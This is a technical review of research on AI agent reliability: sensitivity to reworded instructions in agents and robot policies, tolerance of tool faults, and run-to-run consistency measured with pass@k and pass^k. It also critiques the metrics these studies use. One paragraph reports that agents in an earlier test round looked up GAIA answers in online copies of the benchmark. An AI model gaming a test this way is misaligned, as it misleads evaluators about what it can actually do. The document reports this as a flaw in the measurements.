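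OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task. The main results use a style that imitates hurried typing, with lower-case letters, abbreviations, small mistakes and unfinished sentences. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a paraphrase of it ends with "latest census pls". On τ-bench, the simulated customer was also instructed to keep the new style throughout the conversation.

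The score for *prompt robustness* is a ratio with a ceiling of 1:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with paraphrases}}{\text{accuracy with original wording}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent whose accuracy drops from 50% to 45% under rewording scores 0.9, and so does one that drops from 80% to 72%. Because the ratio compares averages, it stays at 1 if paraphrases make the agent fail one task but succeed at another it had failed. The ratio therefore measures how much rewording lowers an agent's overall accuracy, which is only part of its sensitivity to wording.

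Scores for each agent are on Princeton's dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, and its *Benchmark* page for GAIA. Six of the agents can be identified from the accuracies on Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, *Provider* page for Google, *GPT-5.2* page and *Claude 3 Haiku* page. The points lost and the first four τ-bench scores are calculated here. Those four scores are derived from averages over the two benchmarks and may be off by 0.01 or 0.02.

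| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA score with paraphrases | Points of accuracy lost | GAIA score with tool faults | τ-bench score with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.88 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.91 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.82 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.69 | 14 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.73 | 9 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
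| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.66 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ratio can be misleading for a weak agent such as Claude 3 Haiku. On GAIA, it has the lowest score of all 15 agents, but its accuracy falls by only about four points. On τ-bench, it has a perfect score with an accuracy of 20.5%, but it has little accuracy to lose because it fails most tasks under any wording.

The 15 agents' GAIA scores range from 0.66 to 1.00 and average 0.82. Newer and more accurate models tend to score somewhat higher, but not always. The four agents with the highest GAIA accuracy have scores from 0.77 to 0.96.

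On τ-bench, the average is about 0.90. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to task structure. A customer-service agent has few valid tool calls, so a rephrased request usually still leads to the right one. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can start a different web search, and every later step builds on what that search returns. This fits the argument above about early divergence, although the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

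Some of the loss may come from paraphrases that changed the task. The only filter that Rabanser and colleagues describe removes paraphrases of fewer than ten characters. One of their Eiffel Tower examples names France and Paris outright, which gives away part of the answer and leaves the agent little to work out. Another paraphrase could just as easily obscure a necessary detail, such as the units in which GAIA expects a number.

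Another of their tests somewhat supports this suspicion. It changes the format of an agent's environment, and on GAIA it also edits the question, for example by lowercasing words, adding "please" and "thank you", and writing dates differently. The agents kept 98% of their accuracy on average, so these cosmetic changes do little harm. The larger losses appear only when another model rewrites the whole question.

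Leaked benchmark answers could have had a similar effect. Princeton reports that in an earlier round of tests, many agents looked up the answers directly in online copies of GAIA. The final results come from a version that blocks the common copies. If agents can still reach others, searching with the original wording would probably find them more easily than searching with a paraphrase. Rewording would then appear to damage reasoning when it had only made the answers harder to look up.

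### Are tool faults really easier to handle than rewording?

Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents cope well with technical failures but remain vulnerable to superficial changes in the request. In their fault test, calls to tools and other services can time out or return errors or damaged data. On GAIA, the agents kept an average of 97% of their accuracy under faults and 82% when requests were paraphrased. Thirteen of the 15 agents lost more accuracy from paraphrases than from faults, one lost none from either, and GPT-5.2 lost more from faults.

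However, the fault test is much gentler than it sounds. The software starts a fault on 20% of calls, but it then retries the call up to three times before the agent sees anything. The retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so the share of calls that actually return a fault to the agent is

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

An agent that makes ten calls has about a 19% chance of meeting at least one fault, whereas a paraphrase affects the agent from the first token of every run. The results show that agents withstand rare faults better than constant rewording, but not which is harder to handle at equal strength. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) proposes a design that suits this comparison better because it varies both the strength of the task perturbations and the level of faults.

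The contrast is also weaker on τ-bench, where changes of format can do as much harm as changes of wording. The format test changes the tools' field names, time formats and response layouts but not their content. GPT-5.5 scored about 0.92 on it, compared with 0.99 with paraphrases. In Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, three of the 13 agents lost more accuracy to reformatted tools than to paraphrases. One of the three kept only 72% of its accuracy with the new formats but all of it with the paraphrases. Some agents are fragile in general. In Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* results from the same set, the model kept 81% of its accuracy under faults and 74% with paraphrases.

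### How much of the effect is run-to-run noise

The robustness score does not correct for run-to-run variation. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model that allows it, which removes sampling noise but not numerical nondeterminism. The reasoning models kept their default settings. A failure with a paraphrase may therefore be due to chance rather than the wording.

Capping the score at 1 biases the average slightly downward. If wording had no effect and chance alone moved the ratio around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the cap would lower every value above 1 to 1, and the average score would be 0.98. A score just below 1 is therefore not evidence of sensitivity to wording.

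Chance is not a plausible explanation for a loss as large as Gemini 2.5 Flash's, which scored a ratio of 0.69 on GAIA. Five runs on each of 165 questions make 825 runs. Even if the outcome of every run were independently random, the ratio for an agent with 47% accuracy would have a standard error of only about 0.05, which puts 0.69 about six standard errors below 1.

On τ-bench, each condition has only 130 runs, and the same calculation for an agent with 60% accuracy gives a standard error of about 0.10. GPT-5.2's score of 0.87 could therefore easily be due to chance. The true error is probably smaller, because both conditions use the same tasks and an agent tends to get the same result each time it attempts a task, but differences of a few hundredths between agents on τ-bench still mean very little. Aissi and colleagues could judge their results better because they used a chi-squared test,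 which directly tests whether the gaps between templates exceed chance. Running each paraphrase repeatedly on the larger models would also show which paraphrases lower performance.

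## Experiments that change only the wording: robots following instructions

A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy that maps camera images and a text instruction to motor commands. Many of these policies are language models retrained to produce movements instead of words. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, divides each part of a movement into 256 ranges and assigns each range a token, so it generates movements much as a chat model generates text.

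Most such policies learn by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards. Each demonstration records an instruction, the images, and the robot's movements as it completes the task. Training raises the probability of the recorded movements given the images and the instruction. If the images alone are enough to predict the movements, nothing in this procedure makes the policy use the instruction.

The standard test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, in four suites of ten tasks each. Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal (2026), in *CoBoVLA*, count 1,693 demonstrations for the 40 tasks, or about 42 per task, and each task has one fixed instruction. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* that each released OpenVLA version for LIBERO was trained on only ten instructions and is tested on the same ten, character for character. Training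 on so few instructions is an extreme form of the setting that produces prompt overfitting in text agents.

Researchers can change the wording of instructions by accident. Some copies of the LIBERO software read the instruction from a field that words five of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks differently. Arora and colleagues tested SmolVLA, a small robot policy, on these five tasks with both wordings. It succeeded in 37 of 50 runs with the usual wording and 11 of 50 with the other.

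### Two benchmarks with opposite conclusions

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven features of the LIBERO tasks one at a time, including the camera position, the lighting and the instruction. For the language test, a language model rewrote the instructions by adding irrelevant context, replacing the names of objects with descriptions, or changing how much reasoning the instruction required. In one rewrite, the plate that the robot should push became "the flat surface used for holding food". The table gives success rates across the four suites.

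| Model | Original instructions | Rewritten | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 26.8% | 49.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 81.5% | 15.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 73.2% | 22.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites together | 97.6% | 83.6% | 14.0 |
| π0 | 94.2% | 61.0% | 33.2 |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 63.3% | 22.2 |
| Nora | 87.9% | 67.0% | 20.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 44.2% | 34.9 |
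| UniVLA | 95.2% | 71.8% | 23.4 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 80.1% | 17.4 |

The models lost an average of 25 points when the instructions were reworded, compared with roughly 62 when the camera moved. Fei and colleagues describe the models as largely insensitive to language, but that is true only relative to the larger loss. The description fits OpenVLA-OFT, a later and more accurate version of OpenVLA, much better than the original, which lost about two thirds of its successes.

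RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT trained further by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for completing the task. Rewording the instructions reduced its performance about as much as it reduced OpenVLA-OFT's, so this training gave no visible protection.

In *LIBERO-Para*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. They used only LIBERO-Goal, in which all ten tasks start from the same scene, and wrote 4,092 paraphrases of its ten instructions. Some paraphrases change the action ("Fire up the stove"), some change the object ("Turn on the cooktop"), and most change both.

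| Model | Original instructions | Paraphrased | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 22.8 |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 26.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites together | 96.1% | 63.7% | 32.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.9% | 64.7% | 33.2 |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 35.7 |
| π0.5, language part frozen in fine-tuning | 78.6% | 39.1% | 39.5 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 51.9 |

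Most of the drop in success came from renaming the object. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 90% of the time when the paraphrase kept the object's name and 42% of the time when it used a different one. Training on four times as many tasks did not help, presumably because each object still had only one name.

Kim and colleagues also compared the gripper's path in each failed run with the average path of successful runs. In 80% to 96% of failures, depending on the model, the path was further from that average than any successful path was. The robot was usually attempting something other than the instructed task, rather than performing that task badly.

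Some of the paraphrases only loosely preserve the meaning of the instruction. Those for "Turn on the stove" include "Is the stove heating up?" and "The stove is still off". Average success was about 48% with questions and hints like these, compared with 83% when the wording of the action stayed the same. A person might well answer the question and leave the stove alone, so part of the reported loss is not strictly sensitivity to wording.

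### The same six models on both tests

The two groups tested mostly different models. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) avoided this difference in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* by running the same six released systems three times on each benchmark. Two of the systems, Cosmos Policy and FastWAM, also learn from video or from predicting how a scene will change.

| Model | LIBERO-Plus, language test | LIBERO-Para | Difference |
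|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 91.09% | 82.24% | 8.85 |
| Cosmos Policy | 89.07% | 70.50% | 18.57 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 89.02% | 75.73% | 13.29 |
| π0.5 | 85.97% | 71.33% | 14.64 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 83.88% | 74.26% | 9.62 |
| FastWAM | 66.99% | 51.16% | 15.83 |

Cosmos Policy ranks second on one test and fifth on the other. The rank correlation between the tests is 0.60, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. With only six models, a small change in scores can shift the correlation a lot. Cosmos Policy leads Xiaomi-Robotics-0 on LIBERO-Plus by 0.05 points, less than the variation between runs, and swapping the two would raise the correlation to 0.77. Wang and colleagues also mark their results for both models as awaiting verification.

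The last column is better evidence that the tests measure different things. Every model did worse on LIBERO-Para, but the gap ranged from 9 to 19 points. Chance is unlikely to explain this range, because the LIBERO-Para scores for π0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 are within 0.3 points of those Kim and colleagues obtained.

### When the scene gives the task away

A robot that succeeds with a reworded instruction may have understood the new words, or it may not need an instruction. Fei and colleagues suspected the second explanation, so they removed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still did about as well on LIBERO-Object, a suite in which the robot fetches a named object. When they then asked for a different object from the same scene and counted only fetching that object as success, the success rate fell almost to zero. For example, when told to pick up the butter, the robot picked up the alphabet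 soup, as it had in training.

From this they conclude that models tend to ignore instructions completely. That can't be true on LIBERO-Goal, because the best models succeed there about 98% of the time, and a policy that ignored the instruction couldn't tell the ten tasks apart.

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced every LIBERO instruction with "Do something". Success fell from 94% to 26% for π0 and from 95% to 47% for its successor π0.5. Both models therefore use the instruction, but π0.5 still completed nearly half of its runs without being told what to do. Shuffling the words of the real instruction hardly affected either model, so the words seem to matter much more than their order.

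Zhan and colleagues count success with the instruction "Do something" as robustness and include it in their average score. That is a mistake, because a robot that completes one particular task after such a request has guessed the task from the scene. The mistake also affects how they judge their own remedy, which amplifies the difference that an instruction makes to the model's action scores. A blank instruction should give the remedy no difference to amplify, yet π0's success with one rose from 25% to 63%. The gain probably comes from some other effect of the retraining, and it is not evidence of better instruction-following.

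In a more informative test, Li and colleagues gave the robot the instruction for another task from the same suite but left the scene and the definition of success unchanged. A robot that still meets that definition must have identified the original task without its instruction.

| Suite | How the tasks differ | OpenVLA-OFT, right instruction | OpenVLA-OFT, another task's | OpenVLA, right instruction | OpenVLA, another task's |
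|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Which object to fetch | 98% | 96% | 88% | 1% |
| Long | Several steps, each task in its own scene | 95% | 87% | 55% | 0% |
| Spatial | Which of two black bowls to move | 97% | 74% | 86% | 2% |
| Goal | What to do in one shared scene | 100% | 0% | 76% | 0% |

Li and colleagues turn each pair of scores into a *language share*, the part of a policy's success that depends on the instruction:

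$$\text{language share} = \frac{\text{success with right instruction} - \text{success with another task's}}{\text{success with right instruction}}$$

The figure for OpenVLA-OFT is 2% on Object and 100% on Goal. The Long result is harder to interpret because the swapped instructions refer to things that are not in the scene, so the robot could not have obeyed them. Four of the ten Object swaps have the same flaw, but OpenVLA-OFT still scored 96% on the other six.

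The language share limits what a paraphrase test can reveal. On Object, a paraphrase can lower OpenVLA-OFT's score by only about two points, however poorly the policy understands language, unless the paraphrase misleads the robot more than another task's instruction does. When Li and colleagues paraphrased the instructions, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 had detectable losses only on Goal, of 10.4 and 7.2 points respectively. The original OpenVLA, which needs the instruction on every suite, lost between 15.6 and 38.0 points on each.

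However, a policy can depend on the instruction without being fragile to rewording. π0.5 depends on the instruction for 67% of its success on Object, yet paraphrases did not measurably reduce its success there. On Goal, where every policy needs the instruction, a paraphrase removed 10% of OpenVLA-OFT's successes and 48% of OpenVLA's.

This explains much of the conflict between the two benchmarks. Fei and colleagues averaged over suites that include Object, where OpenVLA-OFT can ignore the instruction, while Kim and colleagues tested only Goal, where it needs the instruction. The choice of paraphrases also matters. OpenVLA-OFT lost 33 points on Goal with Kim and colleagues' paraphrases but only 10 with those of Li and colleagues, who left every reference to an object unchanged. With just those of Kim and colleagues' paraphrases that keep the object's name, it lost about 8 points, close to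 Li and colleagues' result.

The mix of suites can't be the whole explanation. If OpenVLA-OFT lost 33 points on Goal and nothing elsewhere, its average loss over the four suites would be about 8 points, but Fei and colleagues measured 15.6. Their rewrites are probably harsher. Zhan and colleagues tested the same three kinds of rewrite on LIBERO-Goal. π0 succeeded 91% of the time with simple synonyms, but 56% with irrelevant context, 28% with added reasoning and 7% with descriptions in place of names.

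### Combining several rewordings

Giving a robot several wordings of an instruction and combining its answers might help when one paraphrase confuses it. Li and colleagues queried the policy with several wordings, usually four, at every step and executed the proposed movement closest to all the others. Averaging the movements would be riskier, since averaging two good grasps from opposite sides produces a collision. The table shows OpenVLA's success on LIBERO-Spatial. Each row covers 250 runs from the same starting states.

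| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| Training instruction | 85.6% |
| One paraphrase | 47.6% |
| Most central movement, three paraphrases | 53.2% |
| Most confident movement, three paraphrases | 57.6% |
| Most central movement, one paraphrase sampled four times | 58.0% |
| Most central movement, training instruction and three paraphrases | 68.8% |
| One paraphrase, after training on paraphrases | 83.6% |
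| One paraphrase, after equal training on original instructions | 50.8% |

The robot scored 5.6 points higher with three paraphrases combined than with one, though this difference could be chance. It still scored 32 points lower than with the training instruction. Adding the training instruction to the set helped, but using that instruction alone would have worked better.

Li and colleagues explain the failure by splitting each proposed movement into the correct movement, an error b caused by the wording, and random noise ε. For a plain average over K wordings, the expected squared error is

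$$\|\bar{b}\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

Here b̄ is the average of the K wording errors, and σ² is the average squared size of the noise. Adding wordings shrinks the noise term, but it shrinks the first term only if the errors point in different directions and cancel. For a policy that has seen one sentence per task, unfamiliar wordings apparently push the movement in similar wrong directions. Sampling one paraphrase four times scored 10 points higher than decoding it greedily, so there was some noise to remove, but most of the loss remained.

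### Training on paraphrases

Li and colleagues then trained OpenVLA on its own demonstrations for 2,000 more steps, which took about an hour, replacing the instructions with 210 paraphrases. Paraphrasing no longer hurt the robot's performance; it did 2 points better with a paraphrase than with the original instruction. After the same training on the original instructions alone, a paraphrase still lowered its success by 32 points, so the improvement came from the varied wording rather than the extra training. The robot also did well with more conversational paraphrases that it had not seen in training. Its success when given another task's instruction stayed below 3%, so it had not learned to ignore the instructions.

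The gain is larger for policies that initially do worse on reworded instructions. With similar training, Zhan and colleagues raised π0's average success on rewritten LIBERO-Goal instructions from 45% to 67%, but π0.5's stayed at 76%. On OpenVLA-OFT, Li and colleagues eliminated the 10-point loss from rewording on LIBERO-Goal, but success with the original instructions fell by 3 points, as it did in the control.

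New paraphrases may also be harder than the ones in training. Arora and colleagues trained SmolVLA on 27,222 paraphrases and tested it on 200 from LIBERO-Para. Its success rate on those 200 rose from 8% to only 36.5%, and its success rate on the original instructions fell from 83% to 67%.

### Separating the instruction from the movement

CoBoVLA, Arora and colleagues' robot policy, uses the same paraphrases differently. A small text model converts the instruction into a short series of codes, each from a list of 32, and learns to give all paraphrases of an instruction the same codes. A second network plans from the codes and the camera images, and a third produces the motor commands. Neither of these networks receives the words, so they cannot distinguish paraphrases that have the same codes.

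CoBoVLA had a 78.5% success rate on the 200 paraphrases, compared with 36.5% for the retrained SmolVLA. It also did better on the original LIBERO-Goal instructions, with 91.4% over 500 runs compared with 82.8% for the standard SmolVLA. CoBoVLA and SmolVLA differ in much more than the separation of language from movement, so the 42-point gap doesn't measure the value of that design. In a narrower comparison, replacing CoBoVLA's codes with the continuous vectors behind them lowered success on the 200 paraphrases from 77% to 65.5%.

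The codes also show where the remaining failures come from. CoBoVLA succeeded on 81.1% of all 4,092 paraphrases. Its success rate was 91.0% when the text model produced the right codes, about the same as with the original instructions, and 27.2% when it didn't. When paraphrases of an instruction to put a bowl on top of the cabinet called the cabinet a "sideboard", the text model produced the codes for putting the bowl on the plate in 32 of 34 cases. Such misunderstandings are visible in the codes before the arm moves, although the design doesn't prevent them.

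This approach may look better on LIBERO-Para than it is, because the text model only has to recognise ten underlying instructions. A simple program that picks the most similar training instruction might do nearly as well. Li and colleagues found that matching three-letter sequences picked the right instruction for at least 93% of their paraphrases on Goal, although those paraphrases keep the objects recognisable. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this alternative but did not test it.

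### What a wording test has to include

To distinguish a policy that handles rewording from one that ignores the instruction, a test needs a scene in which several tasks are possible, and at least three instructions from the same starting state: the original, a paraphrase and the instruction for another task. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes such a test, with 100 starting states from LIBERO-Goal. A policy that completes the original task with both the paraphrase and the other task's instruction is ignoring the text. If it succeeds with the paraphrase but fails the original task when given the other instruction, it depends on the text and has handled the rewording.

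The wrong instruction should be an ordinary sentence that the robot could carry out, because blank or garbled text can itself make a policy fail. Zhan and colleagues found that π0 succeeded in 25% of runs with no instruction but only 8% when they masked most of the words. Recording what the robot did instead also helps. If it performs the other task, it followed the new instruction, whereas aimless movement may only mean that the text disrupted the policy.

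Repeating the original instruction shows how much results vary by chance. In Li and colleagues' study, two sets of OpenVLA runs with identical instructions differed by 2 points, so a paraphrase effect of that size would be indistinguishable from noise.

People also need to check the paraphrases. In Li and colleagues' tests, a language model had approved every paraphrase, but one of the researchers judged that 32% of them changed the task. Excluding that 32% did not materially change the measured losses. But language models wrote all the paraphrases, only in English, and people may phrase orders to a robot quite differently.

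## Repeated runs of the same agent on the same task

The wording experiments used repeated runs mainly to measure how large a difference chance alone could produce. That variation is itself a problem. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund request in three runs and denies the identical request in two others. Two customers in the same position may therefore get opposite answers, which the agent's average success rate doesn't reveal.

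### pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. At least one of k runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and all k succeed with probability pᵏ. The average of the first probability over a benchmark's tasks is *pass@k*, and the average of the second is *pass^k*. Pass@k dates from 2021 work on code generation, where extra attempts are useful because a test can pick out the program that works. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, introduced pass^k in 2024. With k = 1, both equal the success rate, pass@1.

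Nobody knows p, so researchers run each task m times and count the successes, c. Raising c/m to the power k would overestimate pass^k on average. The standard estimators instead consider every way of choosing k of the m runs. A task contributes to pass^k the share of those choices that contain only successes, and to pass@k the share that contain at least one success:

$$\text{for pass}^\wedge k:\ \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{for pass@}k:\ 1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

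If an agent solves a task in seven of ten runs, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 21 of them contain only successes. The task therefore contributes 21/252, or 0.083, to pass^5. Raising the 0.7 success rate to the fifth power would have given 0.168. The task contributes 1 to pass@5, because with only three failures every choice of five includes a success. The benchmark's pass^5 and pass@5 are the averages of these contributions over all tasks.

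Two invented agents with the same average show why these measures are useful.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Solves every task half the time | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

When an agent fails the same tasks on every run, its operator can identify those tasks and give them to someone else. This is not possible when the failures vary from run to run, but the operator can retry until an attempt works if a program can check the result and a failed attempt does no harm. Without such a check, or when the first attempt does something that cannot be undone, such as sending money, the inconsistent agent is much worse to have.

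### Sixty thousand attempts at fixing software

The largest set of repeated runs here comes from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, which used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from software projects. The agent edits the code, and automated tests check whether it succeeded. The researchers tested three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further with reinforcement learning as a coding agent) and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model at two temperatures and in two *scaffolds*, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its commands. Each of the twelve combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

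The table gives results for two of the combinations at their recommended temperatures. The last column, calculated for this report, is pass@5 minus pass^5, which is the share of tasks on which five runs would include both a success and a failure.

| Model and scaffold | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Mixed results in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
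| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |

DeepSWE falls between the two invented agents. If it solved every task with the same probability of 0.344, its pass@5 would be about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. Its actual scores differ from these enough to show that some tasks are much easier for it than others. A single success is weak evidence that it can do a task reliably. After one successful run, the chance that at least one of the next four runs on the same task fails is 55%, compared with 23% for Devstral-2.

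The overall benchmark score varies much less between runs than the results on individual tasks, because random variation across 500 tasks largely cancels out. DeepSWE's ten scores in R2E-Gym had a standard deviation of only 1.5 percentage points, although more than a third of the tasks would give mixed results in five runs. Across the twelve combinations, the gap between the best and worst of ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. A two-point improvement based on one run of each agent may therefore be due to chance alone.

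How many runs would settle the matter depends on the standard deviation σ and the true difference Δ. To detect the difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each agent needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of the whole benchmark. With σ at 1.5 points, that is 9 runs for a two-point difference and 36 for a one-point difference. The formula treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so it tells an experimenter which agent is better on these tasks. Whether the lead would hold on other software is a separate matter, and more runs of the same tasks won't answer it.

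### Setting the temperature to zero

Greedy decoding did not make the scores any steadier. The table shows the average score over ten runs, followed by the standard deviation.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
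| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The standard deviation is at least as large at temperature zero as with sampling in all six rows. With only ten runs, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter of its value, so the increases may be chance, but there is no sign of the expected decrease. Numerical nondeterminism is enough to make runs diverge without sampling. For DeepSWE in nano-agent, two runs first differed at a median position of the 5th token with sampling and the 56th without it. Both positions are so early that the difference has nearly the whole run to grow.

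DeepSWE's average score did change under greedy decoding, falling 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. The standard error of the 11-point difference is under half a point, so the drop is not noise. The researchers conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. That may be right, but the drop could also come from a mismatch with training. Reinforcement learning trains a model on sampled runs, so greedy decoding makes DeepSWE follow a policy it never used in training. Qwen3-32B, the model DeepSWE was trained from, lost little or nothing. In R2E-Gym, the scaffold in which its developers trained it, DeepSWE scored three points below Qwen3-32B under greedy decoding, although it leads by more than ten when both use their recommended temperatures. An experimenter who chose greedy decoding for reproducibility would have concluded that the training made the model worse.

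### Agreement on tools and agreement on details

Success rates don't show whether two successful runs did the same thing. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* compares the runs themselves. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 recorded runs. The tasks included scheduling a meeting, searching emails for budget figures and working out the value of an inventory.

One measure compares the order in which two runs call tools. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of tools into the other's, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. If one run searches the emails, looks up a contact and creates a calendar event, and another run skips the contact lookup, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A second measure compares the arguments, which are the details the agent fills in when it calls a tool.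 It divides the number of details that two calls share by the number of distinct details across both. Two emails to the same address with different wording share one detail out of three and score 0.33.

Scores averaged 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments. The agents' final written answers matched exactly in fewer than 5% of comparisons. Over ten runs, each model averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 different tool sequences per task, similar to what *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* found for question-answering agents.

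Only similarity in tool order between runs was related to success. Where it was 0.90 or more, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it was lower. Agreement on arguments had only a weak correlation with correctness (0.12, not statistically significant). The study concludes that variation in arguments is harmless and that an operator can use consistency in tool order to judge reliability without knowing the right answers.

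That conclusion goes further than the data allow. The scoring rule marks a run as wrong if it omits a necessary tool, and omitting a tool also lowers the similarity in tool order, so correctness and tool-order similarity are partly related by construction. The argument measure falls to zero whenever two runs call different tools at the same step, so it also reflects differences in tool choice. With this many combinations of model and task, the observed correlation of 0.12 for arguments is compatible with a true one of about 0.3, nearly as strong as the 0.32 found for tool order. The importance of an argument also depends on the task. The wording of an email about a meeting probably rarely matters, but a single different digit in the amount of a refund would be a serious failure.

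Some of the variation was reasonable because four of the tasks were deliberately vague. A request such as "What should I focus on this week?" can have several equally good answers. Agreement on arguments was 0.52 on these four tasks, compared with 0.72 on the others.

Rabanser and colleagues used the same measure of order on GAIA and τ-bench and found less consistency. Their agents chose similar kinds of actions from run to run, but the order varied considerably. Task length may explain much of the difference between the two studies. The office tasks often took only two or three calls, so there were few possible orders, whereas a GAIA question can require a long series of searches and calculations.

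### A consistency score and its floor

For outcomes, Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and scored the agent's consistency as

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(2\hat p_i-1)^2$$

where N is the number of tasks and p̂ is the share of successful runs on each. A task that the agent always solves scores 1, and so does a task that it never solves. A task solved 80% of the time scores 0.36, and one solved half the time scores 0. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), the true value of C is 1 − 4(pass@1 − pass^2). The score therefore depends only on the gap between pass@1 and pass^2, not on how high either of them is.

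Outcome consistency was modest for all 15 models, and the newest ones were not reliably better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more between runs.

Small models also do well for an arithmetical reason. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so C can't be lower than (2 × accuracy − 1)². An agent that solves only 13% of its tasks therefore scores at least about 0.55, however haphazard its successes are, while an agent that solves 50% can score 0. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of raw accuracy, but C is high for any agent that fails nearly every task, so it is fair only for comparing agents of similar accuracy.

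Using five runs also overstates the consistency of inconsistent agents. If an agent solves every task exactly half the time, its true consistency is 0, but five runs will often split four to one or five to zero by chance, so its expected score is 0.2.

As in the paraphrase tests, the reasoning models kept their default sampling while the others ran at temperature zero. A low score for a reasoning model may therefore include sampling noise that is absent from the other models' scores. Rabanser and colleagues warn that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. This effect could be small, since greedy decoding did not reduce the spread of scores in the coding runs.

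### One job, 52 times

A pass-or-fail result doesn't measure how good a piece of work is. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a single task with a continuous score and repeated it many times. The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and it may run 40 experiments to improve it. The score is the AUC, the probability that the program ranks a random late flight above a random punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. Guessing would score 0.5, and the original program scores 0.7148.

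The main experiment combined three agent programs (Hermes, OpenCode and pi) with two open-weight models, and ran each of the six pairings 52 times with the same prompt, data and computing budget. Every run that followed the rules improved on the original program. However, the typical standard deviation within a pairing (0.0107) was larger than the difference between the averages of the best and worst pairings (0.0095).

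Comparisons based on a few runs are close to useless for ranking agents. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the agent with the lower overall average scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. Detecting even the widest gap between two agents on the same model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. In a further experiment, switching to a larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, about seven standard errors, but the smaller model still scored higher in 28% of comparisons between single runs.

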